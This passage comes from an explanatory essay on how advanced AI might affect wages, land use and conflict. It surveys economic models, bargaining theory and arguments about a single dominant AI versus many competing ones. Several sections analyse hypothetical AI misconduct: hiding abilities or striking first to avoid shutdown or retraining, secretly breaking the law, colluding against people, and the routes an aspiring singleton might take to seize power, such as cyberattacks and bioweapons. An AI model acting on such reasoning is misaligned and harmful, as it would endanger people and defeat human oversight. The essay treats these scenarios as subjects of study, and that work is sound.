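where CEU is the computing power needed to replicate the worker in the hardest task they do, and A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce. Restrepo thus agrees with Smith that human work keeps a positive value, because it saves computing power that has other uses. But this value levels off while the economy keeps growing, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

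Average wages in the model nevertheless end up at least as high as they were before AI. Restrepo argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If the market paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if the market is already using everyone efficiently. The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them.

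Smith acknowledges that his argument has the same weak point. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by something they don't need. If the limit is energy, and more energy can always be turned into more computing power, it "could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. He thinks something other than energy will limit AI first, because chip factories have become exponentially more expensive while energy prices have changed little. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that well-paid work was possible, and he recommended laws to keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

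### When land and energy run short

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, expects that the limit eventually will be something people need. He starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here A stands for technology, L for all labour, human and artificial, K for buildings and equipment, and W for land or anything else that investment cannot increase. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labour, equipment and land. If L and K both grow k-fold while technology and land stay the same, the wage is multiplied by k⁻ᶜ.

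If landowners receive a tenth of all income, for instance, a thousandfold expansion of labour and equipment halves the wage (1,000 to the power −0.1 is about 0.5). Technology would only have to double to make up for that, so Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do every job. He doubts they can rise forever, because technology must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

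Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations repeatedly pushed wages down to what a person needed to survive. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people died and labour became scarce again. Barnett argues that if AI can do all the work, this limit disappears and wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses. The most extreme scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is much milder, with wages in cognitive jobs 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI.

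*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, by the economist Philip Trammell, examines when theory predicts such a fall in wages. Robots that replace people perfectly are like a larger population, which doesn't lower wages if equipment grows with it. Wages reliably fall only if the limited supply of something like land makes each additional worker less productive. Trammell also criticises the common argument that nobody will pay a person well if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In an economy where robots do that, a kilowatt-hour produces a great deal of value and may be expensive.

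Trammell thinks this effect is weak at present because natural resources account for only a small share of what the economy pays for. That share could grow. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, show that if labour and machines are poor substitutes for land, land takes a growing share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. In the equation above, c would then not stay at a tenth.

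Trammell also describes how wages could collapse without any shortage of land. If machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, investors will put their money into the machines. People are left with only the most necessary tools, and in the extreme case their wages fall towards zero.

Rising wages today would not show which of these accounts is right. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that wages probably rise with automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

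### Who owns the land

A fall in wages is much less dangerous to people who have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make most people far better off even as it destroys their wages, because they will have income from other sources, such as investments. Korinek's theoretical work shows how much this outcome depends on people having that other income.

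Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and intelligent machines in the same way. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, both supply labour, and both depend on something in fixed supply, such as land. In the simplest version, output is

Y = Tᵅ × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where T is the amount of land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners.

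Suppose landowners receive half of all output, and the land can support a million people when there are no machines. Then someone invents a machine that produces four times as much as a person for the same upkeep. The equation gives two very different results, depending on who owns the land:

- If people own the land and the machines, they do best by adding machines until the last one only just pays for its own upkeep. The land then supports about 1.33 million people. Wages cover only a quarter of what each person needs, and rent covers the rest.
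- If the machines own the land and spend the rent on making more machines, an extra worker adds only an eighth of what a person needs to live. People with no other income die out.

The technology is the same in both cases. The first outcome resembles mutualism and the second is competitive exclusion.

The model assumes that both populations grow whenever they can afford to, which is not true of people in rich countries. The second result depends only on the fact that people cannot live without food, not on this assumption.

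In a more general version of the model, machines keep getting more productive, and the human population shrinks towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep all the property, and AI systems own nothing.
2. AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
3. AI needs something that only human labour can provide.

The second condition requires separate niches, but people and machines already both use land and energy. The third fails if AI can do every job. Korinek also argues that machines wouldn't need people as customers, since they could produce for each other. That leaves people relying on property. In a later version of the model, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving resources for them, or deliberately steering technology.

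Taxing land could pay for such an income. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that when one more machine starts work, landowners gain exactly what workers lose, and the machine's output comes on top of that. A government can tax the landowners' gain without discouraging production, because nobody can respond by making less land. In principle, everyone could then be better off than before.

Restrepo likewise finds that wages and rent together would rise even if land and energy were scarce, and reassures readers that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of people as a group, but many individuals own little besides their labour. It would also stop being true if AI systems came to own property, which is one of Smith's worries.

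Governments have not always stepped in when markets moved resources away from people who needed them. Smith mentions India in the late nineteenth century, where crops grown for sale are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. He still expects most governments to limit AI's energy use if lives are at stake.

### When horses stopped paying for their keep

Horses are the standard example of a working partner that people stopped trading with. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) describes people and horses as living in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. The number of horses in the United States fell steeply after about 1915. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in the same way.

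Smith explains that horses were expensive to keep because they needed city land for stables and human time. Once engines made better use of both, many owners sent their horses to slaughter, even though the horses could pull as well as before and their feed had become cheaper. The horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in pulling, but that work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

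Unlike people, horses could not own land or shares in tractor companies, they could not vote, and their owners decided whether they bred. These differences are legal and political, so they protect people only as long as the laws hold. Horses survived the end of the trade because people kept as many as they wanted for sport and company.

### Sunlight and the argument from space

All of this assumes that land and energy are scarce, yet the solar system contains an enormous amount of both. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. This is the area of a disc with Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, divided by the area of a sphere with a radius equal to Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

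The biologist William Haseltine and the chemist Ugo Bardi see this as a reason for hope. In *A New Form Of Life*, published in *Noema*, Haseltine (2026) argues that AI is alive by any working definition based on biology. According to Huffman (2026), in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?*, Haseltine's essay also suggests that space is probably a better habitat for AI than Earth. Huffman asks why AI would then bother to destroy biological life over Earth's energy and materials.

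In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi accepts that AI would win a direct contest for land, and warns that people might be "paneled out" as solar panels replace farms. Trees also outcompete grass for light, but grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. A solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. On Earth, panels work best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people.

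AI would still need minerals, but Bardi thinks it could get many of them from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, without lifting them out of Earth's strong gravity. In the future he describes, AI systems would also mine whatever ores remain on Earth, while a smaller human population would recycle the ruins of its old cities and probably live with simpler technology.

One weakness of the treeline comparison is that trees cannot grow beyond the treeline, whereas solar panels still work in rainy countries, only less well. Ricardo described a similar case, in which farmers take the best land first and move on to worse land as demand grows. A preference for space would protect Earth for as long as better sites remained available and cheap for AI to reach. But the first factories and power stations would be on Earth, close to existing mines and roads, so the pressure on land could be greatest before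 AI began moving to space.

Yudkowsky argues that abundance elsewhere gives an AI no reason to leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion that the billionaire Bernard Arnault had is $77. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Nor would he buy a biscuit for $77, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy sunlight from an AI only if they could use that light to produce more of what the AI wants than it could produce itself.

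The argument assumes that at least one powerful AI would want all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make money from systems that pursue hard problems persistently, and would replace a system that settled for a single solar panel in the woods. But a system trained to persist at its job would not necessarily want unlimited energy, so this assumption is less certain than the arithmetic. If the assumption is right, distance would not protect Earth, because an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would darken the planet.

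Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about people even slightly could let that light through and lose very little energy. By Yudkowsky's figures, human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them.

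## Theory of conflict: when agents with different goals fight or bargain

Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking. To predict when the stronger side would gain more by taking, it helps to know what agents with different goals would want, and why rivals who want the same thing sometimes fight over it and sometimes divide it. AI researchers have studied the first question, and scholars of war have studied the second.

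### Different goals, same means

A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that searches for a cure for cancer have different final goals, but both can use electricity, money and computing power, and both do better if nobody switches them off. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would therefore have incentives to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals.

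The thesis gives a reason why minds that live in very different ways might still compete. An agent may want far more than it needs. A paperclip machine can run on a little sunlight, but it could make more paperclips with all the sunlight there is.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent can act in each region and can spend resources from one region in another. It assigns a value to every possible state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total value across regions. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

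Suppose the agent can get more out of such a region than it puts in, as with solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

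The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the humans' region reads 1010, a second region reads 0000, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the second region only. If it leaves the humans alone, it can at best burn two of the 0s and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four human digits, it can turn all four 0s into 1s.

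An agent that cares about the human region may still ruin it. If the agent counts the 1s in both regions, its best plan burns three 0s and turns the other three into 1s. That leaves no 0s, so people who liked the pattern 1010 lose it. An AI could therefore harm people by wanting the wrong thing for them, as well as by being indifferent to them.

### What the theorems leave open

Several philosophers doubt that such results predict much about real AI systems. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges a group of these results, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly picked goals do lean towards some kinds of choice, such as those that keep more options open. But he concluded that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

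Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may be of little use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a chip factory gives more power than a television network to an agent that wants to calculate, but less to one that wants to persuade. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

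The theorem is also weaker than the toy universe makes it look. It shows only that the best plan takes something from the region, a condition that a single solar panel in an empty desert would meet. In the toy universe, taking is always destructive because burning digits is the only source of energy. The model also assumes that the agent can find the best plan and that nobody in the human region can resist, offer a deal or strike first.

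These objections don't refute the narrower claim that an agent with an open-ended goal will probably take useful resources if it can do so with little effort or loss and nobody can stop it. The amount it takes depends on how much it wants.

### How much is enough

Imagine that an agent can either accept a guaranteed share of 100 units of resources or gamble on an even chance of getting all of them, with nothing if it loses. The smallest share it would accept depends on how it values additional resources:

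| How value depends on resources | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion, like a count of paperclips | 50 |
| Levels off gradually, like a square root | 25 |
| Rises in proportion up to 10 units, then stops | 5 |

The more resources most people have, the less additional resources add to their own comfort. A second house, for example, adds less than the first. An agent whose values rise in proportion to its resources always wants more, and it values a 1 per cent chance of getting everything as much as a guaranteed 1 per cent share.

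Two sides may be easier to satisfy if only one of them has values that level off. If humans wanted no more than 10 of 100 units and an AI wanted as many as possible, giving humans 10 would satisfy them fully and leave the AI with the other 90.

However, values that level off are not a complete safeguard. An AI that only wants to keep one museum safe could go on adding guards forever, because each one slightly reduces the risk of theft. In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested designing agents that accept any plan that is good enough, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, more powerful agent could count as good enough.

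### Why rivals usually have something to gain from peace

Even an agent that wants everything has a reason to avoid war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his puzzle, war destroys so much that both sides would do better to divide what they both want roughly according to their military strength.

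Suppose humans and an AI both want the same 100 units. If they fight, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 units. The AI can expect 70 units from war (80 − 10), and humans can expect 10 (20 − 10). Any split that gives the AI between 70 and 90 units is better for both than fighting.

This matters for the Highlander assumption because both sides can survive even though each wants all 100 units and the division is zero-sum. They have a reason to bargain, since fighting would destroy 20 units that they could otherwise share.

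The peace may not be fair, since the shares depend on strength, not need. In the film, the immortals cannot split the Prize. In theory, they could draw lots instead of fighting, with better odds for the stronger fighter, but the loser would have to accept the result.

Fearon gives two main reasons why wars happen anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Suppose the AI correctly believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, but humans put it at 40 per cent. Humans then expect 50 units from war (60 − 10) and will offer at most 50, while the AI will accept no less than 70 (80 − 10). *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) reports that when the sides have different information about the balance of power, no way of bargaining can guarantee peace.

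In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) thinks such misjudgements are especially likely between humans and AI. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

### When one side is getting stronger

The other part of Fearon's explanation is the commitment problem. Two sides that know each other's strength exactly may still fight, because one of them would have no reason to keep any promise it made.

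Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have a 95 per cent chance in a few years. As before, each side loses 10 units by fighting. If humans fight now, they can expect 40 units (50 − 10). If they wait, the AI could expect 85 from war (95 − 10), so humans can hope for at most 15 (100 − 85). An equal split that lasted forever would be better for both sides than fighting today. But once the AI is stronger, it has no reason to settle for 50 when it could expect 85 from a war. Humans can foresee this, so they attack now, even though no resource has become scarcer.

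The AI could prevent this war by giving humans something it could never take back. In this example, about 27 units would be enough, because humans could still bargain for up to 14 of the other 73. But it is hard to find anything that a much stronger AI could not take back.

"Attacking" an AI might mean switching it off or retraining it while that is still possible. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its abilities or strike first. An AI whose power is about to fall can also be dangerous. For example, if its developer plans to replace it next month, its best chance to act may be before then.

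Goldstein suggests reducing the risk by measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like humans and letting them take part in democratic institutions. Better measurement reduces misjudgement, and a cap reduces the shift in power. Human enemies have sometimes limited a conflict by observing an obvious boundary that both sides recognised, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. Humans and AI systems might fail to find such limits, and making AI more like humans may help with this.

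### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could help. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with today's rules, under which an AI system is property. Its owner may delete it or retrain it, and has good reason to if its goals differ from the company's. An AI with goals of its own has equally good reason to resist. They represent this with invented payoffs:

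| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack would not solve it, because if the AI broke the promise and won, there would be no court left to punish it. New criminal penalties for AI wouldn't help either, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

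Salib and Goldstein find that giving AI a right not to be deleted is an obvious but fragile remedy. Suppose humans can exploit an AI but must treat it well enough that 1,500 of their 5,000 goes to the AI. The AI now gets more by obeying (1,500) than by fighting back (1,000), and humans still get more by exploiting it (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). But if humans start with 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. Giving the AI even the 1,000 it could get by fighting back leaves humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans also give something up whenever they respect such rights, so a promise to keep respecting them is hard to believe.

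Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small. In their model, each trade gives both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. They would not give AI a right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, because these rights could upset the balance of power.

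The arithmetic depends on both sides expecting to trade for a very long time. If each round has more than a 0.06 per cent chance that trade will end for some other reason, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000 on average (3 ÷ 0.0006). Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to the future would generally mean only that more trades are needed, but when the chance of trade ending is above 0.06 per cent, no number of trades is enough.

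The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter how late it attacks, as if attacking wiped out everything it had earned from trade. An AI that kept its earnings would compare an attack only with future trade, so a long history of profitable trade would not hold it back if it expected little from trade later.

Even when both sides would gain more from trading than from fighting, they may still attack each other, because each does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AI is still weak enough for humans to exploit. Humans would then be giving something up, which would make the offer a more convincing sign that they meant to cooperate.

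There is some evidence from human societies that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. But all these cases involve groups of people with broadly similar abilities, so they are weak evidence of how a partner that could win a war with few losses would behave.

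### Freedom and deals for AI systems

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to eventually push wages below subsistence, has made a related case for giving AI systems legal freedom. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. People might switch it off if it stole or used violence, and it would then make no more paperclips. It could avoid that risk if it were allowed to own property, because it could buy or manufacture them instead. Barnett argues that a wide range of agents with strange goals would then have good reason to obey the law, although some, such as an AI that valued theft for its own sake, would not.

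One objection is that an AI with property rights might gain even more by secretly breaking the law as well. For instance, if human partners were managing a joint business badly, an AI might profit from a pandemic that killed them, since it would not fall ill. The chance of getting caught might not deter it. Bargaining doesn't solve this problem, because the AI cannot demand payment for holding back without revealing the plan. If it made the threat openly and people paid, it could demand more the next day.

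Other proposals are for specific deals with AI systems that are not yet strong. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider paying AI systems to cooperate with people when those systems secretly have goals of their own. The bargaining model shows why small payments might be enough. Suppose such a system has a 2 per cent chance of seizing all 100 units. If it values every unit equally, a guaranteed payment of 3 units is better than rebellion. If it wants no more than 1 unit, any guaranteed payment above a fiftieth of a unit is better.

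The AI would also have to believe that it would be paid. Under current law it could not sue a company that broke its word, and it might suspect that the offer was only a test. The right to enforce contracts would help with the first problem, and a record of honest dealing might help with both.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers a wider range of deals. AI systems might bargain over computing power, payment for their work or the principles that developers train into a successor, and they might accept payment for promising not to sabotage safety research. The paper also suggests ways to make promises more believable, such as having researchers inspect an AI's internal workings to check whether it intends to keep them.

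If such inspection worked, an AI could solve part of the commitment problem in a way no human government can, because nobody can read a president's mind. But the advantage might be greatest between AI systems, which could perhaps inspect each other. They might then find it easier to make binding agreements with each other than with people, and some of those agreements could be against people.

### When the stronger side can ignore the rules

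The most serious objection to all these schemes is that a much stronger party has no reason to keep the rules. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning all 100 units at stake in a war, and would lose 1 unit by fighting, it could expect a net gain of 98 units, so humans could hope for at most 2 from a bargain. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, bargaining would not protect even those 2 units.

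Salib and Goldstein accept this. They expect their proposal to help only with AI of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would still risk something in a war and gain something from trade. They also recognise that an AI might use its new rights to get rich, become far more powerful and then attack. To prevent this, they suggest making an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as reporting how it uses computing power, not buying weapons and not improving itself without human oversight.

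They also suggest making an attack less rewarding for AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI tried to seize power. People could manage without those chips far more easily than AI could. If this threat reduced the AI's expected gain from war in the last example by 20 units, from 98 to 78, humans could hope for up to 22. But the threat works only if the AI cannot disable the system first, and a false alarm could start the conflict the system was meant to prevent.

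Barnett thinks that weakness could also make people safer, since few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who don't run governments or stand in anyone's way. This argument covers deliberate attacks but not other harms, such as clearing a forest where hunter-gatherers live. He adds that AI systems might support rules protecting weaker agents, because each system may one day be weaker than its successors. But such rules could protect outdated AI systems without protecting people.

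When humans have little left to bargain with, the outcome depends mainly on what the AI wants. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would gain from taking the last few units. An AI that wanted no more than 60 of the 100 units would gain nothing from the other 40, so even a very small loss from fighting would deter it, unless it saw the people who held those units as a threat.

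## One dominant AI, many AIs or a merger

The bargaining examples pitted a united humanity against a single AI. In practice there may be many AI systems with different goals, and what happens to people could depend on how those systems treat each other. If one system defeats all the others, the Highlander assumption holds among AI systems, whether or not people survive. If none can, the result is a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or groups hold comparable power. AI systems could also merge with each other or with people, which would leave only one without any killing.

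### How a lead could become permanent

According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" in 2005. He left open whether the future would belong to a singleton, but said he believed it would. Two assumptions support this belief. One is that an AI able to improve its own design will use each gain to make the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. The other is that better technology concentrates power, because the strong can use what they have to get more.

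An AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can defeat or disable every rival. Its lead might instead keep growing until its rivals no longer matter, without any decisive moment.

A head start doesn't always grow, however. Suppose two AI systems follow the same path of improvement and one is three months behind. This table shows how many times as capable the leader is:

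| How capability grows | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of time, because returns diminish | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Doubles every three months | 2 | 2 |
| Doubles every week | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

A three-month lead is overwhelming only if capability doubles in much less than three months. The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's would keep rising only if each doubling took less time than the last.

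Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a single AI, called Sable, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They defend this as realistic in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, on the book's website. Their best guess is that AI systems must cross some threshold before they can develop technologies of their own, and that one system will cross it first. They compare this threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons dwindle to nothing within 500 generations, but at 1.02 they become 20 million. They also note that chimpanzee and human brains are similar in some ways, but only humans built a technological civilisation.

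Yudkowsky and Soares also chose a single AI because a story about several AI factions would be harder to write and full of distracting politics. They accept that there may be no threshold and that competing companies may improve their systems at about the same pace. They don't think this would matter much for humanity, because a group of AI systems could push people aside just as effectively as a single AI could.

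They mention that the Go program AlphaGo and the chatbot ChatGPT had almost no equals when they appeared. But rivals later caught up with ChatGPT, so being first did not give it lasting dominance. The first AI to cross a threshold becomes a singleton only if it can stop the next one in time.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein express this race as an inequality. One AI prevails if

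attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI is behind the leader. The attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the leader wins easily. If the lag is 15 days, the defence takes 3 and the attack takes 30, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive.

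If attacking is quicker than defending, the leader wins even when its rivals are only slightly behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think cyberattacks may work this way, at least when both sides invest little. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, each equally likely to be found. If the attacker finds one and the defender repairs one, the attack has a 99 per cent chance of working. If the defender instead repairs 95, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

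They provisionally expect attacks to take less time than either the lag or the defence, which favours a single winner. But they assume in the model that the leader wants to attack everyone as soon as it can. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union and did not use them to disarm it.

### What an aspiring singleton would need

Beren Millidge leans toward the opposite view. In a January 2026 essay, he takes the point of view of a new AI that wants to rule the world and asks what would help or hinder it. The first thing it needs is a wide lead over its competitors. Because many companies are nearly level, its lead may be only a few months.

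What an AI can do with a lead over its rivals depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. Earlier writers imagined rounds lasting hours or even seconds, because they expected an AI to think at the speed of a computer processor. Current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. An AI with a six-month lead would therefore complete only one or two rounds before its rivals started theirs.

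Millidge also suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns. To get the same improvement again, developers have to keep multiplying the resources they put into training, and the field's steady progress may have required rapidly growing investment. Computer chips are evidence against this, since they improved exponentially for decades although, as far as Millidge knows, investment did not grow exponentially throughout. An AI might learn new skills while it runs, as people do, or rewrite the software around it without retraining. Either would shorten the rounds of self-improvement, though new chips and power stations would still take months or years.

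The leader must then turn intelligence into power before the others catch up. Millidge considers several ways to do it:

- A cyberattack could be the fastest. The leader could delete a rival's models, or plant small errors that spoil them without anyone noticing. Defenders usually have the advantage, but Millidge suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.
- A biological weapon against the staff of rival projects might take weeks or months to prepare. The defenders would have nearly equal AI to help them, and could work in the open.
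- Winning political power or buying up the world's computing capacity would probably take too long.

Strong computer security and other defences keep a dangerous AI from seizing the world, but they also keep a well-intentioned AI from removing dangerous rivals. They make a multipolar world more likely, which is an improvement only if that world is less dangerous than a singleton. A company that fears a singleton also has a reason to race, even with no hope of winning, because staying close behind the leader makes a singleton less likely. But racing adds to the pressure on everyone to neglect safety.

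Even an AI that never gains a decisive advantage might slowly outgrow the rest. Human empires stopped growing partly because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes they collected. An AI could use copies of itself in place of generals and officials, so its size might not hold it back as much.

Millidge's main reason to doubt this outcome is that in strategy games with several human players, when one player pulls ahead, the others join forces against them. Millidge stresses the difference between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody". Suppose four AI systems hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of all power. The leader can beat any one of the others but not all three, which together hold 60 per cent.

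But the coalition has to form before the leader outgrows it. If the leader's power doubles every three months and everyone else's doubles every six, the leader becomes more powerful than the other three combined after about three and a half months. The allies also face a commitment problem, since the one that gains most from the leader's defeat may become the next threat.

If the coalition holds, Millidge expects a small group of powerful AI systems, none of which can defeat the rest. Expansion into space could still upset this balance. He thinks defenders have the advantage across interstellar distances, so whoever settles a region first will probably keep it. An AI that could stop its rivals from launching probes might end up with almost everything, even if those rivals survived on Earth, but it might have to keep blocking launches for thousands or even millions of years. Millidge calls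 confident predictions about any of this foolhardy.

A different problem, raised in the Palladium essay, is that a singleton might break up. The essay argues that a world-sized agent would need specialised parts, which would develop their own interests and, with no outside enemy to unite them, compete and sometimes fight. It also cites mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. This second argument is weak, because a system can work reliably without being able to prove that it will. The argument about specialised parts is better, but it gives people little comfort, because a singleton that lasted a thousand years before breaking up would have had time to decide what happened to them.

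### Competition among many AIs

A common worry about a world with many AIs is that competition would strip them of every value except survival. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge argued against this with examples from biology. Plankton compete fiercely yet remain diverse, which he explains partly by frequency dependence. Human kindness also evolved under harsh competition, because cooperating groups can beat individuals who fight alone. On this view, anger exists to punish cheats, and a rule such as "do not steal" saves people from working out each time whether theft would benefit them.

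Millidge expects similar values to develop among AI systems only under certain conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so the rest can band together against a bully.
- Their dealings are positive-sum, which means that both sides can gain.
- They can detect and punish cheating.
- They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well enough to reach agreements.
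- They can't calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules.

AI systems could meet some of these conditions better than people do. They may have better memories and be able to read each other's internal states, which would make lying difficult. But an AI whose only goal is making paperclips and one whose only goal is making staplers have less to offer each other than two people with many interests do. And an AI that can always work out when cheating is safe doesn't need a rule against it.

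Relations between people and far more capable AI would fail the test of equal power and perhaps that of mutual gain. Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. AI systems could have good reasons to help each other but none to help people.

Kinship has a similar effect. Natural selection can favour helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. If this applies to AI, identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper could spread among them. An AI's relatedness to a person is close to zero. Hendrycks points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and would not want AI to treat people the way people treat cows.

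Like Lo and Zhao, Hendrycks expects selection to act on AI systems. He mainly argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whatever most developers intend. For instance, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

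A small advantage can be enough for one kind of AI to become the majority. Suppose 1 in 100 AI agents is unscrupulous, and these agents spread 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation. They become the majority after 49 generations. That takes more than 24 years if each generation is a new model released every six months, but only seven weeks if agents adapt every day.

If fines and lost customers turned the 10 per cent advantage into a handicap, the same arithmetic would make the unscrupulous kind rarer. But people can punish only what they notice, and Hendrycks warns that selection also favours AI that merely seems useful, or that its owners find hard to switch off.

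Cooperative AI systems might come to value people for moral reasons, but Hendrycks doesn't want to rely on this. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them. An AI maximising total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines.

Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less than it first appears, since both think AI systems might cooperate with each other, though that cooperation need not include humans.

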